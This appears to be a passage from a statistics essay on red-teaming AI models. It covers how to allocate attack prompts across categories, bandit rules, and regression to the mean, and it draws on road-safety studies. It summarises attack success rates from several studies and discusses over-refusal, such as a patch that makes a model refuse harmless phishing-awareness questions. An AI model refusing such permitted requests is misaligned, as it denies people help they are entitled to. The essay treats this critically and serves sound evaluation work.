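| Where the prompts go | Failures suggested by observed rates | Failures to expect |
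|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all 20 categories | 200 | 200 |
| In proportion to observed rates | 227 | 212 |
| Evenly to the five worst | 292 | 241 |
| All to the single worst | 340 | 262 |

If the team knew the true failure rates and picked the five worst categories, it would find about 6 extra failures per 100 prompts. When the rates are roughly normally distributed, the real gain is this ideal gain multiplied by the square root of the reliability, here 0.67, and the apparent gain is the ideal gain divided by that square root. On average, about two of the five chosen categories are not among the true worst five, so around 400 of the 1,000 prompts are spent on categories outside that group. The loss is moderate because most of these categories are still a little worse than average.

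Targeting has a much larger advantage when categories differ widely. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 5, testing only the five worst categories would produce nearly twice as many failures as an even split. But the number of failures is a crude measure of success in either case. The 241 failures from targeting come from five categories, while the 200 from an even split come from twenty. Once engineers understand how the model fails on fraud, they may learn little from another hundred examples.

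### Rules for allocating prompts

An even split ignores earlier results, so luck in those results cannot skew it. Allocating effort in proportion to observed failure rates is a mild form of targeting, but it gives no effort to a category that happened to have no failures.

Neyman allocation, the classical method for estimating the model's overall failure rate, gives more prompts to categories with noisier results. Each category's share is proportional to its weight in the overall rate times the standard deviation of a single result, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In the example, this standard deviation ranges only from about 0.34 to 0.44, so even perfect knowledge of the true rates would reduce the variance of the overall estimate by only about 1%. The method helps more when most categories rarely fail. If nineteen categories fail 1% of the time and one fails 20%, it gives the 20% category about 17% of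 the prompts and cuts the variance by a quarter.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains when rerunning fixed benchmark questions. Its method tries every question a few times, then allocates the remaining runs by estimated variance. Compared with an even split, this reduced the variance of the benchmark score by 12.8% on average with 8 runs per question and by 33.6% with 64. Many questions need few runs because the model gets them right every time or wrong every time. Results are rarely so predictable across a category of varied prompts.

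Neyman allocation can distribute prompts badly if a team estimates the variances from a small first test. A category with a true failure rate of 2% has no failures in ten prompts 82% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, so it gets almost no further prompts. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured the resulting error on a classifier of online comments, dividing the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence. A rule that treated the estimated variances as exact put 1,506 of 2,000 labels into one group, where the ideal was 703. The mean squared error under this rule was 34 times that of the ideal allocation, compared with 1.2 times for an even split.

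Both papers solve this by allowing for uncertainty in the variances. Shen and colleagues use a prior learned from all the questions, much as empirical Bayes does. With the prior from the 20-category example, a category with no failures in ten prompts has an estimated standard deviation of about 0.38, and one with five failures has 0.42, so the two categories get similar shares of the effort.

Other rules come from research on bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. They suit a team that wants to find failures and can adjust its plan after every prompt. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, tests whichever category has the highest value of

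**observed rate + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)**

where *N* is the total number of prompts so far, *n* is the number in that category, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours categories with little data. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, an automated red-teaming system, set *c* to 2. In the 20-category example, the second term would then start at 74 percentage points for every category, far more than the 28 points between the worst and best observed rates. Of the next 1,000 prompts, roughly 90 would go to the worst category and 15 to the best. Horal and colleagues saw similar caution when UCB chose among ten categories of malicious code: each got between 8.7% and 11.6% of the conversations.

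Thompson sampling draws a failure rate for each category from a distribution that combines the category's prior and its results. It tests the category with the highest draw, updates that category's distribution and repeats. The simplest version uses a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. An empirical Bayes prior shrinks the estimated gaps between categories. In the example, the draw for a middling category with 11 failures exceeds the draw for the worst category about 9% of the time with the flat prior and 17% with the empirical Bayes prior, so the empirical Bayes version spreads its prompts more widely.

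The effect can reverse for small categories. The weapons category, with three failures in five prompts, gets a higher draw than the worst of the 20 about 88% of the time with a flat prior, but only 31% with the empirical Bayes prior. If weapons is an outlier, using the flat prior reveals it sooner. But the flat prior also gives every untested category an expected failure rate of 50%, which wastes many prompts when there are hundreds of untested categories.

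*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares a flat prior with one that gives each attack's past success rate the weight of five attempts. The choice is among 30 attacks rather than among categories. On GPT-5.2, using past results raised the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within five tries from 64% to 78%. The gains were 7 points on Gemma-4-26B and 3 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

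Past results can also become outdated. When the researchers put the LlamaGuard filter in front of GPT-5.2, a fixed ranking based on past success fell from 77% to 19%, and the attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. Thompson sampling, which kept updating on new results, reached 25%. A team testing a new model version should give its old failure rates only as much weight as a few new prompts, unless it has evidence that those rates still apply.

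### Why early luck persists

Under any rule that gives more tests to categories with higher observed failure rates, a category's first results affect how much data it gets later. If the model fails unusually often in those first tests by chance, the team tests the category more than it should, but the extra results bring the estimate closer to the true rate. If the model fails unusually rarely by chance, the team collects too little new data, and the estimate may stay too low indefinitely.

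*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this asymmetry makes the average for any given category too low in expectation. The proof covers UCB and the greedy rule, which always tests the category with the highest observed failure rate, and the paper extends it to Thompson sampling. In the paper's smallest example, two categories get one prompt each, and a third prompt goes to the category where the model failed, or to the first category if they tie. If both true failure rates are 20%, the second category's observed rate averages 13.6%. When the model fails the second category's first prompt but passes the other category's, the second category gets another prompt, which the model usually passes, halving the observed rate. When the model passes the second category's first prompt, that category gets no more prompts and its rate stays at zero.

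*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that the bias can also go the other way. Nie and colleagues' result holds for a category chosen in advance and a fixed number of prompts. Choosing the worst-looking category afterwards biases its observed failure rate upward, and so does stopping when a result looks bad. If a team tests a category with a true failure rate of 20% until the first failure, the observed rate will average 40%.

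Both biases appear in the 20-category example if the team runs 200 more prompts in each of the five worst categories and adds the results to the old ones.

| Rate after 2,000 prompts | Expected observed rate | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five targeted categories | 25.1% | 24.1% |
| Fifteen other categories | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| Average of the 20 category rates | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| All failures divided by all prompts | 22.0% | 20.0% |

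The average of the category rates makes the model look slightly safer than it is, because the team didn't retest categories whose failure rates were low by chance. Dividing all failures by all prompts makes the model look less safe than it is, because the team sent more prompts to weak categories. Correcting each category's rate with a prior fitted to the first round, when prompts were divided evenly, removes both errors if the prior is right. This works because, for a given prior, uneven sampling doesn't change what a category's results imply about its true rate.

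### Evidence that targeting finds more failures

The strongest evidence comes from ordinary tasks rather than attacks. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded attempts by a GPT-4o agent at 70 airline customer-service tasks. They weighted each failure from 1 for tasks that only involved looking up information to 5 for tasks involving an irreversible action. They then replayed the records, using each rule to choose which task to try next, and repeated this 30 times with the attempts in different orders. The table gives the weighted failures found with each rule as a percentage of the maximum possible with the same number of attempts.

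| Rule | 50 attempts | 100 | 300 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Highest observed rate × severity | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling, flat prior | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Thompson sampling, prior based on task features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

Both versions of Thompson sampling also multiply each draw by the task's severity. At 50 attempts, the best rule found about three and a half times as much severity-weighted failure as an even split. Judging from the reported failures per dollar, it found about 44 failures instead of 22, with an average weight of 4.9 instead of 2.9. Much of the advantage therefore came from severity weights the researchers assigned before any testing. Information about the tasks also helped, but only at 50 and 100 attempts, before the rule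 had learned much from the results.

The agent's tasks also differed from one another far more than the categories in the running example did. Of the 70 tasks, 24 never failed in any recorded attempt. An even split spent 34% of its first 50 attempts on these tasks, while the best rule spent less than 3%. The score counts repeated failures of one task separately, and each task had 6 to 17 recorded attempts, so a rule could fill most of a 50-attempt budget by rerunning a few tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not mean finding more kinds of failure.

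The advantage shrank at 700 attempts partly because the recorded failures for the targeted rules ran out. A live red team would not have this limit because it can always write new prompts for a weak category, though it might keep finding the same fault.

Horal and colleagues tested targeting in red-teaming itself, again by choosing among attack strategies. Each run divided 200 conversations evenly among the strategies, then used a planning rule to allocate 200 more. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, attacks succeeded in 29% of the second 200 conversations under an even split and in 57% to 70.5% under the adaptive rules. Against LLaMA 3.1 8B, they succeeded in 78% under an even split and 84% to 85% under the adaptive rules. The strategies' success rates must have differed widely against Claude for targeting to help so much, whereas most strategies already worked well against LLaMA.

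The detailed results for LLaMA also show how little a planner may learn about the options it neglects. One strategy succeeded in 4 of 7 attempts, or 57%, under a rule that usually picks the current favourite. Under the other three rules, it was tried 27, 29 and 36 times and succeeded 81% to 83% of the time. If its true success rate were about 83%, it would still succeed four or fewer times in seven attempts about one time in ten. The table contains more than two dozen such rates, so one like this is unremarkable.

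In the same experiment, Thompson sampling never tried a strategy that succeeded in 44 of 51 attempts (86%) under the other rules. The strategy to which it gave 121 of its 200 conversations had about the same success rate. Bad luck in the first 200 conversations would explain why it ignored the untried strategy. This lost the planner hardly any successes, but the lack of attempts did not mean that the strategy was weak. Similarly, when a red team stops testing a category, that does not show that the model is safe there.

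### Reserving a random share

The US Internal Revenue Service faces a similar conflict between finding tax evasion and measuring it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the agency, describes how it separates the two. The agency audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, drawn from every class of taxpayer, to estimate how much tax people underreport. It audits suspicious returns separately and leaves those results out of the estimate.

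Henderson and colleagues used past tax audit data to test whether one set of audits could both find underpayment and estimate it across the whole population. When an algorithm always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, its population estimates were substantially biased. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias.

A red team can copy the agency's arrangement and still find nearly as many failures. Suppose it reserves 200 of its next 1,000 prompts, ten for each of the 20 categories, and sends the other 800 to the five worst. It should expect about 233 failures, compared with 241 if it targets every prompt and 200 if it targets none. The reserved prompts also give it an estimate of the overall failure rate that targeting cannot distort, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the model hasn't changed, adding the 1,000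 prompts from the first round, which were spread evenly across categories, narrows the margin to about 2.3 points. Once the model changes, the earlier results no longer measure its current failure rate, and the reserved prompts may be the only fair sample the team has.

Ten prompts are too few to measure a single category's failure rate precisely, but they can reveal a large increase. If the true rate jumps from 14% to 60%, the team will see at least five failures in ten about 83% of the time, compared with less than 1% if nothing has changed. The team would usually miss a rise to 25%. It can reserve more prompts for categories where a failure would do serious harm, as long as it fixes the numbers before seeing the results and gives each category its intended weight in the overall rate.

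The team can also use the targeted prompts in its estimate by choosing them at random with known probabilities and weighting each result by one divided by the prompt's probability of selection. A prompt that was four times as likely to be chosen as another then counts a quarter as much. Henderson and colleagues use this method to get unbiased estimates while still favouring suspicious tax returns. The method fails if some categories have no chance of selection, and its estimates can be very noisy. In Nie and colleagues' simulations with 8 to 40 samples, similar weighting had two and a half to four times the mean squared error of the biased average, while setting aside separate samples for estimation raised the error by at most 35%.

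For a team that works in two rounds, Shen and colleagues offer a simpler method. The team calculates the overall rate separately for each round, weighting every category as intended, and then combines the two rates in proportions fixed in advance. The result is unbiased if every category gets at least one fresh prompt in the second round, however unevenly the team divides the rest. It will be imprecise if some categories get only one or two prompts, so the team still needs to set a higher minimum. Morikawa and colleagues recommend such minimums for groups that matter for safety, and advise evaluators to publish how many samples each group received.

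## Measuring whether a fix worked

Suppose the engineers patch the worst category in the 20-category example, and its observed failure rate falls from 34% to 20%, or 10 failures in 50 fresh prompts. The category's corrected rate before the patch was 26.2%, so about 8 of the 14 percentage points are regression to the mean.

The other 6 points could easily be due to chance. The category's true failure rate before the patch is uncertain by about 4 points, and drawing 50 new prompts adds noise. Together they give the second score a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so even if the patch did nothing, the second test would show 10 or fewer failures about one time in four. The best estimate is that the patch lowered the failure rate by 6 points, but the 95% range runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 8.

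To judge whether the patch worked, the team needs more information about the old model. Testing the patched model on thousands more prompts would measure the new rate precisely, but the old rate would still be uncertain by 4 points, so a 6-point fall would be only 1.5 standard deviations from no effect.

### Running both models on fresh prompts

A road engineer can't know how many accidents a rebuilt junction would have had if it had been left alone. AI developers can usually keep the old model, so the strongest design is to draw fresh prompts and run them on both versions. This comparison excludes the 17 failures that put the category at the top of the list. The old model's score regresses to about 26%, and any gap between the two scores comes from the change to the model or from chance in the new test.

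To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about this many prompts per model:

***n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true failure rates of the old and new models, and each model gets its own prompts.

| Rate without the patch | Rate with the patch | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
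| 26.2% | 20% | 720 |
| 26.2% | 13.1% | 140 |
| 26.2% | 5% | 40 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

Confirming the 6-point improvement would take 1,440 prompts, or 720 per model, which is more than the team used to test all 20 categories. A test with only 50 prompts per model would detect the improvement about 11% of the time. Small changes in the assumed rates also affect the required number. Using 26% instead of 26.2% raises it to about 770 per model. But a small test can detect a patch that nearly eliminates the failures.

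Testing both models on the same fresh prompts usually reduces the number needed, because a hard batch then raises both failure rates. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 360 prompts are enough, each run once on each model. If the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also fails, about 120 are enough. The team can also pool results across patches. With five patched categories, testing each model on its own 144 prompts per category would show whether the patches work on average, but not which ones work.

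Selection can bias the result again if the engineers try several patches and keep the one with the best score. Suppose they try five that do nothing and test each on 50 different prompts. The lowest of the five failure rates will average about 19%, slightly better than the 20% that looked like a success. The team should test the winning patch again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

A new version often contains changes besides the patch, so a side-by-side test measures the combined effect of all the changes. To isolate the patch's effect, engineers can apply only the patch to a copy of the old model and compare the copy with the original.

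### Keeping the two tests comparable

A side-by-side test can still mislead if the two attack success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues require that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing and that each rate measure its own probability well. In practice, the team has to hold constant the attackers' goals, the attack conditions, the number of tries and the grader's accuracy.

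The goals, which are the things attackers ask the model for, need to be actually harmful. In the published set of 160 prompts mentioned earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A prompt in another category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A patch that made the model refuse such requests would lower the attack success rate but make the model worse.

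To keep the attack constant, a team may need to generate new attack text for each version of the model. Many attack programs adjust their wording until it works on a particular model. If the team replays attacks tuned against the old model, the new one will probably look safer than it is. A fairer test lets the program attack each version from scratch, with the same goals and budget. Human attackers should have equal time with each version, without knowing which one they have. Settings such as the temperature and system prompt should also match, unless they are part of the fix.

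The number of tries per request can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%, but the first attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request and the rival had one.

In one experiment, researchers sent each of 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models 49 times at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A team that counts a request as successful if any of many tries succeeds could therefore mistake the effect of a higher temperature for a failed patch.

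The effect of a patch also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If every prompt in the category has a 26% chance of success per try, at least one of ten tries will succeed 95% of the time. Lowering the chance to 20% only reduces that to 89%, so the patch does little against an attacker who keeps trying. But if 26% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, a patch that reduces that share to 20% lowers the success rate by 6 points however many times the attacker tries.

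A grader's errors can differ between models, as they do between categories, so using the same grader for both versions is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail half the time. A grader that correctly judges 80% of each model's responses reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. It catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses. The false gap of 14 points is as large as the whole fall in the patched category.

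In a study of attacks on leading models, two graders often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader gave Claude Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a grader based on ChatGPT reversed the order (64% against 36%).

A patch can easily change how a model words its refusals, and with it the grader's errors. To check, people can label a random sample of responses from each version, without knowing which version wrote them. If the labels show how often the grader catches real failures and how often it flags harmless responses, the team can correct each rate:

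**true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)**

In the example, the correction gives 50% for both models. But dividing by 0.6 makes the sampling error about 1.7 times as large, so the team needs nearly three times as many prompts for the same precision. It also needs enough human labels to estimate the grader's errors.

### Patching a random half

If the engineers have several flagged categories to fix, they can patch a randomly chosen half and leave the rest for later. Both halves were picked for their bad scores, so on average they regress equally. Comparing them can also separate the effect of the patches from that of other changes in a new version, since a general change should affect both halves. The comparison works even if the old model is no longer available.

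In the 20-category example, eight categories had 12 or more failures, with an average observed failure rate of 27.5%. Without any patch, their average should fall to about 23% on a retest. Suppose the engineers patch four of the eight, chosen at random, and the team runs 50 new prompts in each of the eight. The difference in average failure rate between the patched and unpatched categories would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a 6-point benefit would be hard to detect. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard deviation would be about 3 points, because the four patched categories may happen to be easier or harder than the other four. Using more categories would help, as would running the old model on the same prompts.

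Vogelesang describes the same design for roads. An engineer finds sites with similar records and tosses a coin to decide which to treat, but the accident counts are usually too small to give a significant result. Such trials are rare, which is the subject of Elvik's (2021) report *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies*. Leaving a dangerous junction untreated for the sake of an experiment is also hard to defend. This is less of a problem for AI developers, because they can run the trial on an unreleased model and patch the remaining categories afterwards.

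The design assumes that a patch affects only its own category. If training the model to refuse phishing requests also makes it refuse fraud requests in the unpatched half, the comparison understates the benefit. The comparison overstates the benefit if failures move from the patched half to the unpatched half.

### Estimating the rate without a fix

If a team has only the old results and the new model, for example because a supplier has withdrawn the earlier version, it has to estimate how the model would have scored without the fix. An empirical Bayes before-and-after study starts from the corrected rate, adjusts it for any general change in the model and compares the result with the retest.

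Suppose engineers patch the five worst categories, whose observed rates average 29%, and the retest gives 20%. Correcting the first results for regression to the mean lowers their average to 24%, so regression accounts for about 5 of the 9 points. The team also retests the other fifteen categories, which average 17% both times. This unchanged average can hide a general improvement in the model, because the first test made those categories look slightly better than they were. Their corrected first-test average is 18.6%, so 17% on the retest is a relative improvement of about 9%, unless the difference is due to chance. The same improvement would lower the expected rate for the five patched categories from 24% to about 22%, leaving only about 2 points attributable to the patches.

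An inaccurate prior makes the estimate inaccurate. Hirst (2003) discusses this problem for accident prediction models that have gone out of date. If roads have become safer since researchers fitted the model, it predicts too many accidents and makes a treatment look more effective than it is. The same happens to a red team whose prior comes from an older AI model that failed more often. If the prior's average failure rate were 30% instead of 20%, the category with 17 failures in 50 would have a corrected rate of about 32%, and the apparent effect of the patch would double from 6 points to 12.

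Some direct evidence supports such corrections. The researchers who gathered the Ontario records tested their *k* + 1 rule on a British study of yellow bars painted across the approaches to roundabouts. That study used untreated control sites and found that the bars cut the relevant accidents by 57%. A simple before-and-after comparison of the treated sites alone gave reductions of 64% to 76%, depending on the minimum number of earlier accidents required to include a site. The corrected estimates were 52% to 63%. The test involved at most 36 sites, so it can show only that the correction moves the estimate in the right direction by about the right amount.

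Comparing patched categories with unpatched ones, without any correction, is the weakest of these designs. It accounts for a general change in the model but can increase the error from regression to the mean. In the example, a team would see a fall of 9 points in the five patched categories and no change in the other fifteen, and would credit the patches with all 9. If nothing had changed, the patched group would still fall by 5 points on average and the comparison group would rise by nearly 2, which would look like a benefit of 7. Comparison categories are more useful if their first scores were as bad as those of the patched ones, but a team that has patched all its worst categories will have no such categories left.

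### Road evidence with and without the corrections

For decades, most road engineers evaluated a treatment only by comparing accidents before and after it. Elvik (2017), in *Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge about the level*, found no evaluation of blackspot treatment before 1977 that allowed for regression to the mean. Elvik grouped the evaluations by what they controlled for, a comparison that goes back to a 1997 review of 36 before-and-after studies.

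| What the studies controlled for | Change in injury accidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −55% |
| Traffic volume | −39% |
| General trend | −27% |
| Regression to the mean | −26% |
| Trend and traffic volume | −33% |
| Trend and regression | −17% |
| Trend and migration | −2% |
| Trend, regression and migration | 0% |

Migration here means a rise in accidents at neighbouring, untreated sites. The table suggests that better studies find smaller benefits, and Elvik concludes that the case for blackspot treatment is "in ruins". But each row covers different studies of different roads, so the controls may not explain all the differences. With so many rows, some probably depend on only a few studies.

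Elvik also shows how people can go on believing in a remedy that doesn't work. An American manual advises engineers to consider a stop or yield sign at a junction with five or more crashes of a certain kind in three years. Crashes will usually fall after such a bad period, so the signs will seem to work even if they have no effect. A company that patches every category with more than 15 failures in 50 would likewise see regular improvement, even if its patches did nothing.

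Regression to the mean can also make punishment look effective. A 1971 book on South African bus drivers dismissed this explanation and linked sudden improvements to disciplinary action. Of the 142 drivers, 20 had three or more accidents each in the first period. Together, those 20 had 66 accidents in the first period and 35 in the second. Elvik applied the regression formula to the records, and it predicts 28 accidents in the second period without any discipline.

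The Flemish blackspot programme gives a more favourable result. In *Redesigning black spots in traffic*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues evaluated 134 junctions that the government rebuilt between 2004 and 2007. They left out the crashes from 1997 to 1999, which had put the junctions on the list, and started the "before" period in 2000. This removes regression to the mean in much the same way as fresh prompts do. They also combined each junction's record with a prediction based on its traffic, which makes the individual estimates less noisy.

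To allow for the general trend, they compared the rebuilt junctions with 211 blackspot junctions still awaiting work and with all injury crashes in Flanders. Before the rebuilding, crashes at the rebuilt junctions had changed from year to year at about the same rate as in both comparison groups. Afterwards, injury crashes there fell by 24% relative to the first group and 27% relative to the second. The 99% range for the 24% estimate is 13% to 34%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

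Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 40% to 52%. The later journal version, *Safety effects of an extensive black spot treatment programme in Flanders-Belgium* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014), reports a fall of 46% to 57%. At a similar set of Flemish junctions, regression to the mean had lowered injury crashes by almost 9% before any work began. If the same was true of these 134, an uncorrected comparison with 1997–1999 would have shown a fall of about 31% instead of 24%.

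The rebuilding cut injury crashes by 37% at the junctions with the least traffic on the main road. At those with the most, crashes fell by only 14%, which could be chance. De Pauw and colleagues suggest that some busy junctions were on the list because of their traffic and had no particular fault to repair. A patch for one category may likewise do less than expected if the model's real weakness is the language of the prompts.

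Results for single types of treatment are far less certain. Eight Flemish junctions converted from priority rules to roundabouts had 13% fewer injury crashes, but the 95% range extends from a fall of 51% to a rise of 57%. An Australian evaluation of 1,599 projects, cited by De Pauw and colleagues, found 30% fewer casualty crashes overall and a 70% reduction from roundabouts. To avoid regression to the mean, it counted earlier crashes only between the application for funding and the start of work.

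The disagreement between these programmes and Elvik is smaller than it appears. Studies in the table that controlled for regression to the mean, whether or not they also controlled for the trend, found reductions of 17% to 26%, and the Flemish estimates are close to the upper figure. Only the studies that also accounted for accident migration found almost no benefit. The Flemish study counted crashes within 100 metres of each junction and did not test whether crashes had increased further away. Whether blackspot treatment works therefore depends largely on whether accidents really migrate.

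### Whether accidents move down the road

The idea comes from a Middlesex Polytechnic study of 133 treated sites in 16 London boroughs. According to Commercial Motor's *Do accidents move down the road* (1984), accidents fell by 22% at the treated sites in the three years after the work but rose by 10% on neighbouring roads and junctions. If the neighbouring roads and junctions had a little over twice as many accidents as the treated sites before the work, the rise would have cancelled the benefit.

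One explanation, summarised by Vogelesang, is that drivers become less careful on the next stretch of road when they no longer meet an obvious hazard. Huddart (1984), then chief traffic engineer of the Greater London Council, objected in *Accident migration* that neighbouring accidents also seemed to rise after treatments that drivers could not see and so could hardly have reacted to. Huddart suspected instead that the apparent rise was a statistical effect.

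Regression to the mean can produce this pattern. Engineers did not pick the neighbouring sites, so those sites' earlier counts were more likely to be low by luck. In the 20-category example, if nobody changes the model, the failure rate of the five worst categories should fall by 17% on a retest and that of the other fifteen should rise by 10%. These figures are close to London's, so selection alone can create an apparent effect of that size, though this doesn't prove that the London result was an illusion.

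Sites near a blackspot may also be more dangerous than average, since much the same traffic passes through them. If so, a low accident count at a neighbouring site would tend to rise towards a higher average than it would at an ordinary site, and a correction based on ordinary sites would wrongly count part of that rise as migration. *Spatial modelling of road accident data* (1992) takes up this idea and measures how closely accident rates at adjacent sites are related, using the London data and new records from Birmingham.

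The strongest evidence for real migration comes from *‘Accident migration’ following the implementation of highway engineering schemes* (1992), which separates changes in the underlying accident rates from changes due to chance. It finds that regression to the mean can make accidents appear to migrate but does not explain the migration observed at treated sites. Why the underlying rates changed is still unclear, because traffic may have shifted to other roads without anyone driving less carefully. The dispute would be easier to settle if engineers had chosen the treated sites at random, since accident rates at neighbouring sites would then not be expected to regress in a particular direction.

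### Failures and refusals that move

A patch could move an AI model's failures to other categories. Training the model to refuse one kind of request might make it handle another kind worse. People might also change what they ask. Someone who can no longer get the model to write a phishing email may ask for a "customer notice" with the same content, which the team might file under a different category.

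With the old model still available, the team can test for the first kind of migration directly by running both versions on fresh prompts from the untreated categories, but small increases are hard to detect. If a patch lowers the failure rate by 6 points in five categories, a 2-point rise in the other fifteen cancels the benefit, assuming all categories matter equally. Detecting a 2-point rise from 18.6% with 80% probability takes about 6,200 separate prompts per model. With 50 prompts per model in each of the fifteen categories, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so finding no change would not rule out a 2-point rise.

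A fixed set of prompts will miss failures that shift to other kinds of request as attackers adapt. To look for these, the team can randomly assign attackers to the old or new version and let them pursue a harmful goal however they like. If the patch only diverts attackers, they will succeed about as often against both versions, though perhaps with different kinds of request.

A patch can also make the model refuse harmless requests. One that makes it refuse every message containing the word "phishing" may prevent many harmful responses, but it also turns away an office worker who wants to recognise a suspicious email. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies of such attacks define safety as refusing harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The team should therefore also test both versions on a second set of fresh prompts, made up of harmless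 requests that resemble the harmful ones. About 430 prompts per version are enough to detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 5% to 10%.

Even a small rise in wrongful refusals can outweigh a patch's benefit if harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose users make 100 harmless requests about phishing for every harmful one. If the patch lowers the failure rate on harmful requests by 6 points and raises wrongful refusals by 5 points, the model refuses about 80 more harmless requests for each harmful response the patch prevents. That would be a poor trade if the harmful response were a rude joke, but it might be acceptable if it were working instructions for a weapon.

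## Reading scores on test sets built from past failures

Developers often keep the prompts that made one model fail and run them on every later version. This causes more regression to the mean than choosing the worst categories does, because the team may have run each prompt only once. It also adds a second bias that rerunning the old model does not remove.

To see where that bias comes from, count a failure as 1 and a safe response as 0, and split each result into three parts:

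**result = prompt difficulty + the model's own weakness + chance**

A single failure, scored as 1, can be split into prompt difficulty, the model's own weakness, and chance. Prompt difficulty is the rate at which comparable models fail on the prompt. The model's own weakness is its failure rate on the prompt minus theirs, which is negative if it does better than they do. Chance is the remainder after subtracting both from 1. If comparable models fail on a prompt 30% of the time and this model fails 80% of the time, a single failure splits into 0.3 for difficulty, 0.5 for weakness, and 0.2 for chance.

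Prompts that the old model failed tend to be high on all three parts. When the team reruns them on the old model, the chance part averages zero, but the difficulty and the old model's weaknesses remain. The resulting drop in failures is ordinary regression to the mean. A new model faces the same difficulty but has different weaknesses, so it will tend to beat the old model on these prompts even if the two are equally safe overall.

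### Two equally safe models

In this invented example, the old and new models would each fail on 20% of a pool of 1,000 prompts. A team runs the old model once on the whole pool, keeps the 200 prompts that model fails, and then runs both models on those 200.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts in pool | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Prompts kept | Old model fails again | New model fails |
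|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Hard for the old model only | 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 64 | 4 |
| Hard for the new model only | 100 | 5% | 80% | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Easy for both | 700 | 5% | 5% | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 130 | 74 |

The old model failed all 200 prompts the first time, because the test set contains only prompts it failed. On the rerun, it fails 65% of them and the new model fails 37%. A team that reruns the old model corrects for luck but still sees a 28-point improvement where none exists.

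The new model could even be worse overall. If 200 prompts were hard for the new model only, and 600 were easy for both, its overall failure rate would be 27.5%. It would still fail only 39% of the prompts kept from the old model's failures, against 65% for the old model. The set contains very few of the prompts that are hard only for the new model, because the old model usually passed them.

Keeping only prompts that the old model fails twice in a row makes the comparison less fair. In the original example, about 130 prompts would remain. On a third run, the old model would fail 79% of them and the new model 42%, so the false improvement would grow to 37 points. The stricter rule removes prompts that the old model failed by chance, which leaves a higher concentration of the old model's own weaknesses.

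Real successors often share training data and methods with the models they replace, so they probably share some weaknesses too. This overlap makes the bias smaller than in the example. The bias should grow as later models become less like the one that supplied the prompts.

### Noisy selection in an image benchmark

Researchers have measured how much chance alone can distort scores, in a case where selection made models look worse rather than better. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. When another team used the same method to build a new version, ImageNet-v2, classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. One possible reason was that years of work on the original test had produced classifiers that did well only on its images.

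Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a simpler explanation for most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2. Its builders had tried to match the difficulty of the original images by asking roughly ten people whether each candidate photograph fitted its label, then choosing photographs with the same spread of approval rates as in ImageNet. But the candidates came from an unfiltered pool with lower true approval rates on average, so a high measured rate was more likely to be due to luck than the same rate in ImageNet.

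To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 people per image. Approval averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, whereas the earlier measurements had put ImageNet-v2 slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. Correcting for the noise left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained, so noisy selection accounted for about 70% of the drop.

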